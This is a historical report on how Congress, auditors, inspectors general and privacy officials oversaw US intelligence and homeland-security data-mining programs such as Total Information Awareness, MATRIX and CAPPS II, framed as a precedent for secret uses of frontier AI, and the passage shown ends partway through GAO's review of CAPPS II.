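# How Intelligence Analytics Contractors Were Overseen Before Deep Learning, and What That Suggests for Secret Uses of Frontier AI

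## What these analytics programs were, and who could oversee them

In the 1990s and 2000s, US security agencies paid companies to build computer systems that searched large stores of records for suspects and threats. The records came from the agencies' own files, state governments and businesses that sell personal data. Demand rose sharply after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which exposed how poorly federal agencies shared what they knew about suspected terrorists. Some of the systems were public and some were secret. Congressional committees, auditors, privacy officials and judges each had some power to check them. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, raises the same oversight problem because companies and security agencies use some of it out of public view.

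The technique was usually called data mining, which meant using computers to search large data sets for patterns or connections that a person would not find by hand. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Mining and Homeland Security*, updated in August 2008, contrasts it with an ordinary database query, in which the user already has a guess and tests it. In data mining, an algorithm examines many relationships at once and picks out the ones that stand out. Some of the tools used machine learning, including neural networks that were tiny by 2026 standards.

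### What the systems did

Most of these programs began by joining databases, which specialists call information fusion. MATRIX, which the Florida company Seisint built and several states shared, combined more than 3.9 billion records from thousands of sources. It held driver's license photographs, property and bankruptcy filings, criminal histories, pilot licenses and data from commercial sellers. A police officer could search by part of a name and retrieve the matching records.

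Other systems followed links between people. In 1999 and 2000 an Army unit ran a project called Able Danger for the military's Special Operations Command. The project searched a reported 2.5 terabytes of classified and public data for hidden associations between individuals.

The most contentious function was scoring. CAPPS II, an airline passenger system that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) planned, would have rated travelers green, yellow or red and kept those rated red off the plane. Within days of September 11, Seisint, on its own initiative, scored people on a "High Terrorist Factor" using age, gender, ethnicity, credit history, driver's license activity and links to suspect addresses. It gave federal and Florida agencies a list of 120,000 names, and later claimed that several arrests followed within a week. Seisint reportedly dropped the score from MATRIX, but critics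 pointed out that no public official document confirmed this.

Officers used MATRIX mostly for ordinary criminal investigations. They ran 1,866,202 queries during its 21-month pilot. Only 2.6 percent of the investigations it assisted concerned terrorism or national security, while about 41 percent concerned fraud or robbery.

### Starting from a person, starting from a pattern

Most arguments about these systems distinguished subject-based searches from other kinds. A subject-based search starts from a known person or lead and follows that person's connections. In an invented case, a bomb goes off outside a courthouse, and the police trace the van that carried it to the man who rented it. They type in his name, and the computer returns the forty numbers he called that month and the addresses behind them. One of those addresses belongs to a woman who shared a storage unit with him. According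 to the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), this kind of search automates what a detective would do anyway with enough time.

A pattern-based search looks for unknown people who fit a description of suspicious behavior. Even if there has been no bomb, an analyst can search for anyone who, in the past ninety days, rented a van, paid cash for a storage unit and bought a large amount of fertilizer. The computer checks everyone in the database against that description.

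Suppose the database covers 10 million people, ten of whom are plotting an attack. The description catches eight of the ten, which would be very good, and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand. That still produces about 10,000 false positives, so fewer than one flagged person in a thousand is a plotter. Even if the false positive rate were a hundred times lower, the list would still include about 100 innocent people alongside the eight plotters.

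The description is also harder to derive for terrorism than for credit card fraud. A bank can learn what fraud looks like from a huge number of confirmed cases, but terrorist attacks are few and unlike one another. A witness from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a Senate committee that terrorism is too rare for sound statistical modeling. The National Research Council committee was slightly less skeptical. It had little doubt that subject-based searches were useful, but called the value of pattern-based ones "very unclear" where no confirmed cases exist to learn from. It still thought a modest research program might be worth the money.

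Taipale (2007), testifying to the Senate, called the distinction a popular but generally false dichotomy. That is a fair description of the engineering. The committee itself called the division rough and noted that real systems mix the two, for instance by using one search to produce a list of leads and another to narrow it. In the invented case, though, narrowing the list means looking more closely at 10,000 innocent people, who still lose privacy.

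The distinction also determined what agencies had to tell Congress. A 2007 law required them to report their data mining every year, but defined data mining as pattern-based searching only. In its March 2009 *Data Mining Report*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the spy agencies, explained that its analysts often started link analysis from a known suspect, and that the law did not cover this.

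### The companies

The biggest contracts went to integrators, companies that combine other firms' software with their own and deliver a working system to the government. SAIC, Booz Allen Hamilton and Lockheed Martin were among the largest. Lockheed Martin was the main contractor for CAPPS II, and SAIC was the main contractor for Trailblazer, a system to help the National Security Agency (NSA) sort intercepted communications. These firms also supplied staff who worked inside the agencies, and the agencies had trouble counting them. Contractors took part in the technical debate as well. *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications*, which Senator wrote while at SAIC, discusses which common criticisms of data mining were valid and which of them good design could overcome.

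National laboratories did a smaller share of the work. The Energy Department owns them, but universities and companies run most of them under contract. Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest, two of these labs, worked on ADVISE, a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tool that drew relationships among people, organizations and events as a graph.

Information resellers collect personal data from public and private records and sell access to it. They included Seisint and ChoicePoint, a 1997 spin-off of the credit bureau Equifax. Buying from them was legally attractive because laws that limit what the government may collect often do not limit what companies may collect, and the government can legally buy the data from them. Koontz (2007), in *Homeland Security*, testified for GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, that DHS had planned to spend about $9 million on reseller data in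 fiscal year 2005. Agencies generally did not monitor how their staff used the data.

Start-ups joined this work through In-Q-Tel, the venture fund of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). *The CIA's In-Q-Tel Model* (Molzahn, 2003) traces the fund to 1998, when senior CIA officials decided that the agency had fallen behind the private sector in information technology. At the CIA's request, Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, set up a nonprofit corporation called Peleus in February 1999. The CIA chartered and funded it that July. It launched publicly on September 29 as In-Q-It, led by Gilman Louie, a former Hasbro Interactive executive (In-Q-It, 1999), and was later renamed In-Q-Tel.

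A 13-person office inside the CIA gathered the agency's technical problems, removed the classified parts and passed them to In-Q-Tel. In-Q-Tel looked for companies that could solve them and sell the product commercially. It received about 600 business plans a year and funded about ten, typically investing $500,000 to $2.5 million in each. Louie estimated that about 80 percent of the firms it backed in 2001 had never worked for the federal government. Coster (2013), in *Venture capitalism for spy games*, put the total at 200 companies backed since In-Q-Tel's founding. Palantir, the data-analysis company, was an early beneficiary.

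In-Q-Tel coordinated closely with the CIA but did not need its approval for deals. The CIA office administered the contract, but according to Molzahn, In-Q-Tel made the decisions and delivered results, and the agency did not manage it as it would an ordinary program. This suited start-ups, but it gave CIA managers less say over the early stages of a technology than they would have had with a conventional contractor.

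### Who could check them

Congress's strongest power was over money, but it normally used that power coarsely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* (March 2003), lawmakers approved research money for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as part of one large account, and the statute did not name individual projects. Committees put their wishes about particular projects in the reports that accompanied a bill, which agencies treated as binding. For firmer control, the appropriations committees could write a funding condition, a clause that barred spending on a program either entirely or until the agency met stated requirements.

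The House and Senate intelligence committees had access that other committees lacked. They could hold closed hearings and set secret budgets in a classified annex, the part of a spending or authorization law that the public does not see. By contrast, when the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on Able Danger in September 2005, the Defense Department directed the people involved not to testify, so the senators heard from one participant's lawyer instead.

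GAO could audit programs, publish its findings and recommend changes, but it could not order them, and the CIA had long resisted its audits. Agencies usually agreed with GAO's recommendations but did not always carry them out. Koontz told Congress in 2007 that DHS officials had acted on GAO's privacy recommendations or said they were doing so, but the department's policy on reseller data was still a draft. GAO was still telling DHS in September 2011 to improve its oversight of data-mining systems already in operation, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Collection Methods in Government Accountability Office Reports*.

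An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, reports both to the head of the agency and to Congress. Inspectors general could question staff and read classified files, so they could settle disputes that outsiders could not. Several people who had worked on Able Danger said it had identified one of the September 11 hijackers, Mohammed Atta, before the attacks. The Defense Department's inspector general investigated and reported in September 2006 that the evidence did not support their claim. Staff of the Senate intelligence committee separately reached the same conclusion.

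Privacy officers were newer. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 gave DHS a Chief Privacy Officer to ensure that technology did not erode privacy protections, and a 2004 law created a similar post under the Director of National Intelligence. These officials could review plans early, which auditors seldom could. Their duties were to advise, review and report, and neither could cancel a contract.

Contracting officers, the civil servants with legal authority to sign, change and end a contract, could oversee these programs and were in a position to know what the company had promised and delivered. Even contract negotiations could reveal problems. Hank Asher, the founder of Seisint, resigned from its board in August 2003 after contract talks with Florida's state police raised questions about alleged drug-smuggling flights in the 1980s. He reportedly never faced charges over the flights. But contracting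 officers are responsible for performance, price and contract terms, not for judging whether the public would accept a system.

Courts could act only when someone with standing sued or when a law required a judge's approval in advance. Suing was hard because people rarely know that a secret system has flagged them. Newspapers had no formal power and depended on sources willing to talk, but the public first learned of the NSA's warrantless interception of international calls from press reports in December 2005.

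In 2008 a National Research Council committee found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the existing programs for detecting terrorists by automated database analysis. It recommended that agencies test every such program, classified or not, for effectiveness as well as legality before deploying it.

### What the two privacy laws required

The Privacy Act of 1974 governs how federal agencies handle records about citizens and permanent residents. An agency that sets up or changes a "system of records" must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, describing the data, whom it covers, how it is used, and how people can see and correct their files. The agency must also keep to the purposes it has stated.

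The definition of a system of records left out a good deal, because it covers only records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or other identifier. A pattern-based search retrieves people by behavior. In ODNI's 2009 report, the intelligence director's research arm said it maintained no system of records because it did not look up Americans by identifier in its data sources.

Agencies could also exempt themselves from much of the Privacy Act, and the Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* describes the main routes. The CIA and agencies whose principal function is enforcing criminal law could remove any of their record systems from most of the act by publishing a rule and giving reasons. A separate exemption protects classified information. Some duties survive even the broadest exemption, including limits on disclosure and the core of the public notice, but individuals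 lose most of their rights. A federal judge in Virginia reasoned in 2004 that an agency's use of its exemption power extinguishes any claim the person might have had. In a 2007 case against DHS in Ohio, the court found that the records listed the plaintiff as a "lookout and/or a suspected terrorist", and held that this label, which the plaintiff would have wanted to contest, made the records exempt.

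The E-Government Act of 2002 added the privacy impact assessment, a written review of what personal data a system will use and how the agency will protect it, done before the agency builds or buys the system. As head of the White House budget office, Bolten (2003) gave agencies the working rules in *Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act of 2002*. The official who approves an assessment cannot be the one who wrote it or the one buying the system. Agencies must publish the assessment and update it when a change, such as systematically adding purchased data, creates new privacy risks.

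Agencies did not have to assess national security systems, including those used for intelligence activities and code-breaking. They also did not have to assess occasional queries of a commercial database using existing technology, so an analyst could look people up one at a time in a reseller's files without triggering a review. When an agency did write an assessment, it could withhold any version that would reveal classified information. As a result, the TSA had to publish an assessment of a passenger-screening system, while the NSA had no such duty for Trailblazer.

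### The main programs

Most of these programs appear in the Congressional Research Service's 2008 survey. The years given are for development or the pilot, except where a program went into regular use.

| Program | Agency | Contractor | Years | Main overseers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able Danger | Army, for Special Operations Command | Details classified | 1999–2000 | Defense Department inspector general; congressional committees | Army deleted the data in 2000; inquiries came years later |
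| Trailblazer | NSA | SAIC | About 2000–2006 | Defense Department inspector general | NSA abandoned it |
| Total Information Awareness | DARPA | Several, including an SAIC subsidiary | 2002–2003 | Appropriations committees | Congress banned funding, except for unnamed parts in the classified budget |
| CAPPS II | TSA | Lockheed Martin | 2003–2004 | GAO; Congress; press | TSA canceled it |
| Secure Flight | TSA | Several | From 2004 | GAO; DHS Privacy Office | TSA dropped commercial data and risk scores |
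| MATRIX | Florida and other states, with federal grants | Seisint | 2003–2005 | State officials; civil liberties groups | Federal money ran out; four states remained |
| ADVISE | DHS | National laboratories | 2003–2007 | GAO | DHS ended it |
| Automated Targeting System | Customs and Border Protection | Run by the agency | Cargo modules from 1997 | DHS Privacy Office; public comment | DHS cut data retention from 40 years to 15 |
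| Terrorist Surveillance Program | NSA | Telephone companies, by press accounts that some of them denied | 2001–2007 | NSA inspector general; a few leaders in Congress | Administration moved the surveillance under a special court |

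## How Congress defunded Total Information Awareness, and what continued

Total Information Awareness (TIA) became the best known of the data-mining programs largely because the Pentagon did not classify it. Its managers gave speeches, invited companies to compete for the work and published budgets. In September 2003, 20 months after the program's office opened, Congress banned its funding. Parts of the work then continued inside the intelligence agencies under new names.

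### The office, its projects and its contractors

John Poindexter, a retired admiral, and his friend Brian Sharkey took the idea to defense officials shortly after the September 11 attacks, according to Shane Harris's *TIA Lives On* (National Journal, 2006). Both men had worked on earlier DARPA technology programs. Poindexter had also been President Reagan's national security adviser and a central figure in the Iran-Contra scandal, in which White House officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the money to Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had refused to fund. In January 2002 DARPA opened an Information Awareness Office, which Poindexter ran.

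The office collected existing DARPA projects, started new ones and planned to join them in a single prototype, which DARPA would hand to other agencies to operate. Genisys was meant to let an analyst query many databases at once without knowing how each was organized. Genoa II was software to help teams of analysts reason together, and Human Identification at a Distance was intended to recognize people by face or gait. Genisys Privacy Protection was supposed to hide identities from analysts who had no authority to see them and to catch anyone who misused the data.

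The Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery program pulled relationships among people, organizations and places from text such as intelligence messages, then tried to learn which patterns of connections indicated a plot. Its manager, Ted Senator, described the job as finding "dangerous groups of needles hidden in stacks of needle pieces." Some of the research used data unrelated to terrorism. *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004) reported that David Jensen of the University of Massachusetts used the Internet Movie Database to predict whether a film would take in more than $2 million on its opening weekend. Jensen said that Poindexter's staff liked the work because the data linked people, organizations and events, as counterterrorism data does.

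Outsiders had difficulty telling what all this cost. Edward Aldridge, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, told reporters that TIA had $10 million for fiscal year 2003. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, counted $112 million. The Congressional Research Service used DARPA's budget documents to calculate a total of $137.5 million for the whole office that year, and $317 million over three years. Aldridge's figure covered only the work of integrating the projects, while DARPA's director counted everything the office managed.

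In late 2002 Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm in Arlington, Virginia, owned by SAIC, won a $19 million contract to build the prototype. Sharkey, one of the two men who had persuaded the Pentagon to pursue the idea, was an executive at Hicks. Universities and smaller companies did much of the research on the component projects.

### Tests on real intelligence

DARPA described TIA as research, but working intelligence analysts tested it. DARPA and the Army's Intelligence and Security Command (INSCOM) set up the main test site at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, where DARPA supplied software and training and the Army supplied people and data. The data included information about Americans that intelligence agencies could already lawfully hold. DARPA also tried some tools on information from prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. It tested Genisys with invented records and mock terrorist teams that devised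 the plots.

DARPA almost certainly expected operational results. In its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), it planned to apply the system between 2003 and 2005 to "real-world data and real users to solve real-world problems." By late 2003 the NSA, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and five other military organizations had joined the tests or planned to. DARPA had also drafted an agreement with the FBI, which nobody had signed as of March. Agencies with secret budgets were already trying out the tools while Congress was writing limits for DARPA.

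### The Wyden amendment

William Safire, a conservative columnist at *The New York Times*, warned readers that the Pentagon would soon hold a file on every American's purchases, prescriptions, emails and trips. Senators Charles Grassley, Bill Nelson and Chuck Hagel asked the Defense Department's inspector general to look into the program. On January 23, 2003, the Senate unanimously approved Senator Ron Wyden's proposal to put a condition on the program's funding, and Congress enacted a slightly modified version on February 13.

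The Wyden amendment gave the administration 90 days to send Congress a detailed report on TIA, or lose the money. The report had to cover:

- planned spending and schedules for every project, with target dates for deployment
- how well the system was likely to predict terrorist acts
- its likely effect on privacy and civil liberties
- the laws governing the data it would collect, and any that would have to change
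- the Attorney General's recommendations for limiting the harm

The president could avoid the cutoff by certifying that producing the report was impracticable and that stopping the research would endanger national security. Research could otherwise continue, but nobody could deploy any part of TIA or transfer it to another agency until Congress specifically authorized and funded that step. The amendment exempted military operations abroad and foreign intelligence work against people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents.

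Rosenzweig (2003), in *Congress Should not Prematurely Short-Circuit the Total Information Awareness Program*, argued against the amendment for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He agreed that Congress should approve a system like TIA before anyone used it domestically. But he objected that the amendment barred domestic use by default, so a determined minority could block it forever by preventing a vote, ending the debate before it began. He also predicted that agencies with both foreign and domestic duties, such as the FBI, would avoid cooperating for fear of breaking the law.

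The amendment was meant to change the default. Under the usual arrangement, DARPA could have handed its tools to a police agency without Congress voting on TIA, because the money came out of one large research account. Wyden also distrusted the Pentagon's assurance that it would use only lawfully collected data. On the Senate floor in May, Wyden (2003, *Intelligence Authorization*) argued that the government could lawfully obtain almost any information about any citizen. He announced that he would object to any bill that might undo the amendment until he had reviewed the bill.

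The Pentagon meanwhile created two boards to watch the program, one of senior officials and one of outsiders, the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee.

### DARPA's report and the new name

DARPA's report reached Congress on May 20, 2003, the day it was due. DARPA renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness, saying the old name had led some people to think the system would compile dossiers on US citizens. The report gave budgets through 2005 and described in detail the nine projects that DARPA acknowledged would raise significant privacy questions if applied to data about Americans. DARPA called its analysis of those questions tentative because most of the work was still research. Agencies that wanted to use the tools would first have to complete a legal review. The report recommended no changes to the law.

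It was weaker on whether the system would work. DARPA set four goals for the design, including a warning within an hour of a triggering event and patterns that covered at least 90 percent of known past attacks by foreign terrorists. None of the four limited false positives, although the Congressional Research Service had calculated in March, on optimistic assumptions, that investigators might have to check about 200 innocent people for each terrorist they found. DARPA answered that it would combine several methods and tag a suspect only after multiple checks.

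Even so, three months after the amendment passed, the public could read a list of TIA's projects with their budgets, test sites and deadlines. Most of what outsiders later knew about the program's parts traces back to this document or to DARPA's budget papers.

### The prediction market

The Senate had started to act against TIA before the late July 2003 scandal that people often connect with the program's end. On July 14 Senator Ted Stevens, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, introduced a defense spending bill that banned both research on TIA and its deployment. CBS News, in *Senate Targets DoD Spy Program*, attributed the tougher language to Senator Daniel Inouye, the committee's senior Democrat, with tacit approval from Stevens. The administration objected that the bill would "deny an important potential tool in the war on terrorism."

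Two weeks later Wyden and Senator Byron Dorgan publicized FutureMAP, a smaller project in Poindexter's office. FutureMAP was a prediction market, in which traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at ten cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 10 percent. DARPA and two private partners planned to let people trade online on events in the Middle East, including terrorist attacks and assassinations. DARPA had listed the project in an appendix to its May report and wanted $8 million for it over two years.

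The Pentagon canceled the market less than 24 hours after the senators disclosed it, The Washington Times (2003) reported. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, told a Senate hearing, "I share your shock at this kind of program," though he defended the office for being imaginative. Poindexter resigned in August. Wyden later said the episode had given him an additional incentive to end the whole program. The episode probably made the ban easier to pass, but the Senate was already considering the ban because of the searching of personal records, which FutureMAP did not involve.

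### Section 8131

House and Senate negotiators defunded Total Information Awareness in section 8131 of the defense spending law for fiscal year 2004. The Senate passed the final bill 95 to 0, and it became law on September 30, 2003. Wyden told Government Executive, "The lights are out" (*Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, 2003).

The section barred any federal agency from spending money on TIA and defined the program to include its components and "any successor program." In the statement accompanying the law, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), the negotiators ordered the Information Awareness Office to close immediately. They let DARPA keep four of the office's projects, which they declared were not part of TIA: two wargaming projects, a system for detecting biological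 attacks early, and the work on translating and transcribing foreign languages.

A separate and more important exception allowed "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism, which the law described only in its classified annex and funded through the intelligence budget. Agencies could deploy those tools in military operations abroad, or in intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. The inspector general's auditors later merged the two exceptions and wrote that Congress had kept four projects for foreign intelligence, but the law and the accompanying statement treat the exceptions separately.

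The final law was looser than the Senate's July bill. The July bill, in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), had banned TIA research everywhere in the government and expressly covered any component that moved to another agency. The final law kept a broad definition but made an exception for the intelligence agencies. Section 8131 of the final law also protected only citizens, whereas the Wyden amendment and the July bill had protected "United States persons", a legal term that includes permanent residents.

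On the day the negotiators' agreement came out, Wyden's office publicly acknowledged, in *Congress to Eliminate "Total Information Awareness"* (2003), that intelligence agencies could keep using tools developed under TIA. The specific tools, the agency using them and the amount of money involved were secret.

### An audit of a canceled program

In *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), the Department of Defense Inspector General asked whether DARPA's development contracts included controls that would keep the technology properly managed once agencies used it. The auditors worked from January to October 2003 and published on December 12, ten weeks after the ban became law. They visited DARPA, interviewed Pentagon lawyers, privacy officials and intelligence overseers, and read the solicitation, the contracts and the statements of work. They list no visit to INSCOM and no interviews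 there, although the tools were running at its sites. They did not test the software or examine the data.

They concluded that the technology might prove valuable against terrorism, but that DARPA could have done more to reduce the chance of government abuse. They gave four reasons why it had not. DARPA had not done a privacy impact assessment. Aldridge's office had supervised the program lightly at first and had not made DARPA bring in privacy, policy and legal experts. DARPA's engineers were used to building technology without thinking much about the rules for its use. And DARPA held that planning for privacy in real operations was not its job, because its own tests used only artificial data or intelligence from normal channels.

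DARPA had signed three contracts and one "other transaction" agreement, a flexible deal outside the ordinary procurement rules, to develop the system's architecture. The three contracts required no work on privacy, and the agreement included one privacy item from a subcontractor.

The auditors recommended that Aldridge's office, in coordination with DARPA, carry out a privacy impact assessment before research on this kind of technology continued and appoint a privacy ombudsman to examine each tool. They acknowledged that the law exempted intelligence systems from such assessments, but thought one prudent because senior officials had said the tools would go to domestic law enforcement. They described the risk mainly as financial, since the systems might need expensive changes before anyone could deploy them.

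DARPA's director objected that the agency was not developing a system for domestic law enforcement, that Congress would have to approve any such use, and that the auditors should have stated more clearly that no assessment was required. The Pentagon's research director accepted both recommendations but argued that the two new boards already did the equivalent of an assessment. He also wanted the auditors to conclude that TIA had not violated US privacy policies. The auditors replied that they had not said or concluded that any violation had occurred. This did not clear the program, because their aim was to examine controls and contracts, not to look for violations. They also accepted his argument about the boards, which left the first recommendation with little force.

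Steven Aftergood, who tracked government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, called the audit "a gentle rebuke." The auditors said their findings would still apply if the Pentagon pursued similar technology, but they had addressed them to the acquisition office and DARPA. By the time Aftergood read the audit, the most sensitive surviving projects were moving to the intelligence budget, so the advice no longer reached most of the people who needed it.

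### Basketball and Topsail

Sniffen's February 2004 report for the Associated Press was an early account of where the work had gone. Officials confirmed that some projects had moved to intelligence offices, and people who knew the contracts said these included some of the 18 Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery projects. Congressional officials would not say which projects had ended, and Aftergood said the whole thing looked "like a shell game."

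Two years later Harris identified two of the projects from documents and unnamed intelligence sources. Both had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), an office in NSA headquarters that funded computing research for all the intelligence agencies. George Tenet, the CIA director, had founded ARDA in 1998 on the model of DARPA. It had a secret budget and eight technologists.

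One part of TIA that continued was the prototype system. After the ban, Sharkey wrote to Hicks & Associates' subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that the firm would now call the work "Basketball." Another employee reminded staff to refer to TIA as terminated. A Defense Department document showed that Basketball had full funding until at least September 2004 and was being tested at a center that ARDA and SAIC ran together. The document described Basketball as a "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype system." The inspector general's auditors had used the same phrase in their list of TIA's development agreements.

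The other was Genoa II, which became Topsail. In October 2005 the Air Force Research Laboratory gave SAIC a three-year, $3.7 million Topsail contract. *SAIC to help Air Force improve technology for intelligence analysis* (2005), in Military & Aerospace Electronics, covered the contract and quoted the program manager. The contract was therefore public, but to connect it to Genoa II, a reader would have had to notice that its description of Topsail's purpose closely matched old descriptions of Genoa II. By February 2006 the laboratory was canceling Topsail for lack of funds. That month Newsweek reported, in a passage that SourceWatch reproduces, that Topsail was the surviving core of TIA. Harris's documents suggest that Basketball fits that description better.

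At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing that month, Wyden asked whether several of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, said he did not know, and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, said he had no knowledge of it. Michael Hayden, Negroponte's deputy and until recently head of the NSA, replied, "Senator, I would like to answer you in closed session." Democracy Now! transcribed the exchange in *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*.

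DARPA's privacy research fared worse. Peter Harsha, who handled government affairs for the Computing Research Association, a group of academic and industrial computer scientists, wrote in 2004 that one of the main privacy projects had lost its funding. He repeated the point in *Total Information Awareness* (Harsha, 2006), where he welcomed Harris's findings. The table compares these outcomes with the spending DARPA had planned.

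| Project | Planned spending (fiscal years) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype system | $53.8 million (2003–2005) | Moved to ARDA as Basketball |
| Genoa II | $50.8 million (2003–2005) | Moved to ARDA as Topsail |
| Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery | $44.6 million (2002–2005) | Some projects moved to intelligence agencies |
| Genisys | $22.8 million (2003–2005) | Officials would not say |
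| Human Identification at a Distance | $32.2 million (2002–2004) | Officials would not say |
| Genisys Privacy Protection | $13.8 million (2003–2005) | A main privacy project lost its funding |
| Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment | $41.7 million (2002–2004) | Stayed at DARPA |
| Early detection of biological attacks | $33.4 million (2002–2004) | Stayed at DARPA |
| FutureMAP | $8 million (2004–2005) | Pentagon canceled it in July 2003 |

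### Did the ban work?

Wyden wanted to stop the government from turning TIA on Americans, and as far as the public record shows, the ban did that. It closed the office and barred the use of the surviving tools against citizens in the United States. Harris found no document showing that the NSA had used TIA tools in its warrantless eavesdropping. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, told him that the NSA had not done so as part of TIA research, but would not discuss what the agency did separately. Doug Lenat, whose company Cycorp had worked for Poindexter's office, described the resulting gap in its budget as an "enormous seven-figure deficit." The sums known to have survived the ban are small compared with the $169.2 million that DARPA had requested for 2004, although the classified total is unknown.

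Harsha complained that the ban had ended the most useful part of TIA and hidden the rest. He meant a project at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center to build a "privacy appliance", which DARPA had agreed to fund for three years. The owner of a commercial database would install the appliance between the data and the government. It would refuse queries that could reveal a person's identity, including sets of queries that were harmless individually, and it would keep a log that nobody could alter. Harsha's association had opposed deploying TIA until researchers solved the privacy problems, but it had also opposed halting the research. He thought it perverse that some of the people now calling for more privacy research had been among the loudest in demanding that Congress cancel TIA.

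He seems to be right about the privacy work, though the evidence is thin, consisting of one canceled project and Harris's statement that the privacy features of the prototype "may have been discontinued or scaled back" after the move to ARDA. Poindexter warned in an interview with CSO (2004) that an emotional debate could leave the country with less effective and more invasive tools, but he was not a neutral judge.

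The ban only partly explains why the research continued in secret. ARDA awarded $64 million for a similar data-mining program in September 2002, before the controversy began, and at least six of the companies and researchers it chose also worked for Poindexter. The NSA and CIA were already among the agencies testing TIA's tools or planning to, and DARPA had always meant to give those tools away. A classified version would probably have existed whatever Congress did. Congress also wrote and funded the exception that let the agencies continue, so people who concluded in 2006 that the agencies had defied Congress were wrong.

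The ban did remove the public version of the program. The House had voted to extend the Wyden amendment for another year, without the Senate's ban on research. Extending it would have kept the work at DARPA, under published budgets, and the auditors' advice would have reached the people running the program. It would not have prevented foreign intelligence uses, because the amendment exempted those too. On the evidence that later emerged, extending the amendment looks like the better choice. Jim Harper, who ran the privacy group Privacilla, gave the best argument for the ban at a conference in 2004, when he said that opponents go after programs while they are small because big ones are too hard to kill. But TIA's prototype was only a $19 million contract when Congress voted, and it still got a new sponsor.

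## Passenger screening under conditions written by Congress and checked by its auditor

In the week it defunded Total Information Awareness, Congress took a milder approach to CAPPS II, the TSA's planned system for rating airline passengers. The TSA could keep building and testing the system, but it could not spend money to deploy it until GAO reported that the system met eight conditions. GAO found that it met one of them. The Department of Homeland Security canceled CAPPS II in August 2004, and the TSA then spent more than four years on Secure Flight, a simpler replacement that compares passengers with government watch lists.

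### How CAPPS II would have rated a passenger

Airlines had run a passenger screening system, CAPPS, on their own reservation computers since 1998. It applied rules to each passenger's itinerary, checked the name against a watch list and picked out "selectees" for extra searches. The TSA estimated that it selected about 15 percent of passengers. After a November 2001 law required computer screening of every passenger, the TSA set out to improve on CAPPS with a new system that it would run itself.

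GAO's *Aviation Security* (2004) lays out the plan. Suppose a woman books a flight from Denver to Boston.

1. The airline asks for her full name, home address, home phone number and date of birth, and sends them to CAPPS II.
2. Before the flight, CAPPS II passes these details to one or more commercial data companies. They compare the details with their own files and send back only a score, which shows how confident they are that she is who she claims to be.
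3. CAPPS II then searches government databases, including classified intelligence, and rates her an acceptable, unknown or unacceptable risk.
4. When she checks in, the airline's counter receives her rating. An acceptable passenger gets an ordinary boarding pass. An unknown one gets a pass with a code that sends her for extra checks. An unacceptable one gets no pass, and the police decide whether to let her through, question her or take her into custody.

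Step 2 kept the TSA from holding the companies' files, but it made mistakes hard to fix. The TSA planned to refer passengers who complained about commercial data to the company that held it. Licensing agreements might have prevented them from learning the company's name, and the company might have had no duty to correct its records. Hilary Shelton of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, argued that the system would burden low-income and minority travelers most, because they often have little credit history. The TSA's answer was to try several companies' files in turn.

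The TSA expected CAPPS II to single out only 1 to 3 percent of passengers. With 2 million people flying each day, that would have cut the number picked for extra checks from about 300,000 to 60,000 or fewer. The reduction was a good argument for the system, but nobody had tested the forecast.

The system's purpose also grew. The TSA first described it as a way to find foreign terrorists. By August 2003 the agency had added domestic terrorists and was considering adding people wanted for violent crimes and people in the country illegally. DHS denied that any of this expanded the mission. GAO disagreed and warned that extra purposes could lead to more innocent people being flagged and higher costs.

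### The eight conditions

Representative Martin Sabo, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored the conditions, which became section 519 of the homeland security spending law for fiscal year 2004. President Bush signed the law but said he considered the requirement for a GAO report "advisory," according to Government Executive's *Report renews questions about passenger-screening system*. Presidents have often objected to laws that let an office of Congress hold up an executive agency.

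GAO delivered its report on February 12, 2004. The table gives each condition in simplified form, with the main reason for the result.

| Condition | Result as of January 1, 2004 |
|---|---|
| Passengers whom the TSA delays or keeps off a flight can appeal and correct errors | Not met: the TSA had not decided what data passengers could see |
| Errors in the databases will not produce a large number of false positives | Not met: the TSA did not know the error rates |
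| The TSA has stress-tested the search tools and shown that the system accurately predicts who is a threat | Not met: the TSA had tested it on 32 simulated records |
| An internal board oversees development | Met: but the board had about 50 large programs to review and was struggling to keep up |
| Safeguards reduce the opportunities for abuse | Not met: the security plan was an incomplete draft |
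| Security measures protect the system from hackers | Not met: the TSA had postponed its risk assessment |
| Policies establish effective oversight of how staff use the system | Not met: the TSA had not written all the operating rules |
| The system's architecture raises no specific privacy concerns | Not met: the TSA had not explained why it wanted exemptions from seven Privacy Act provisions |

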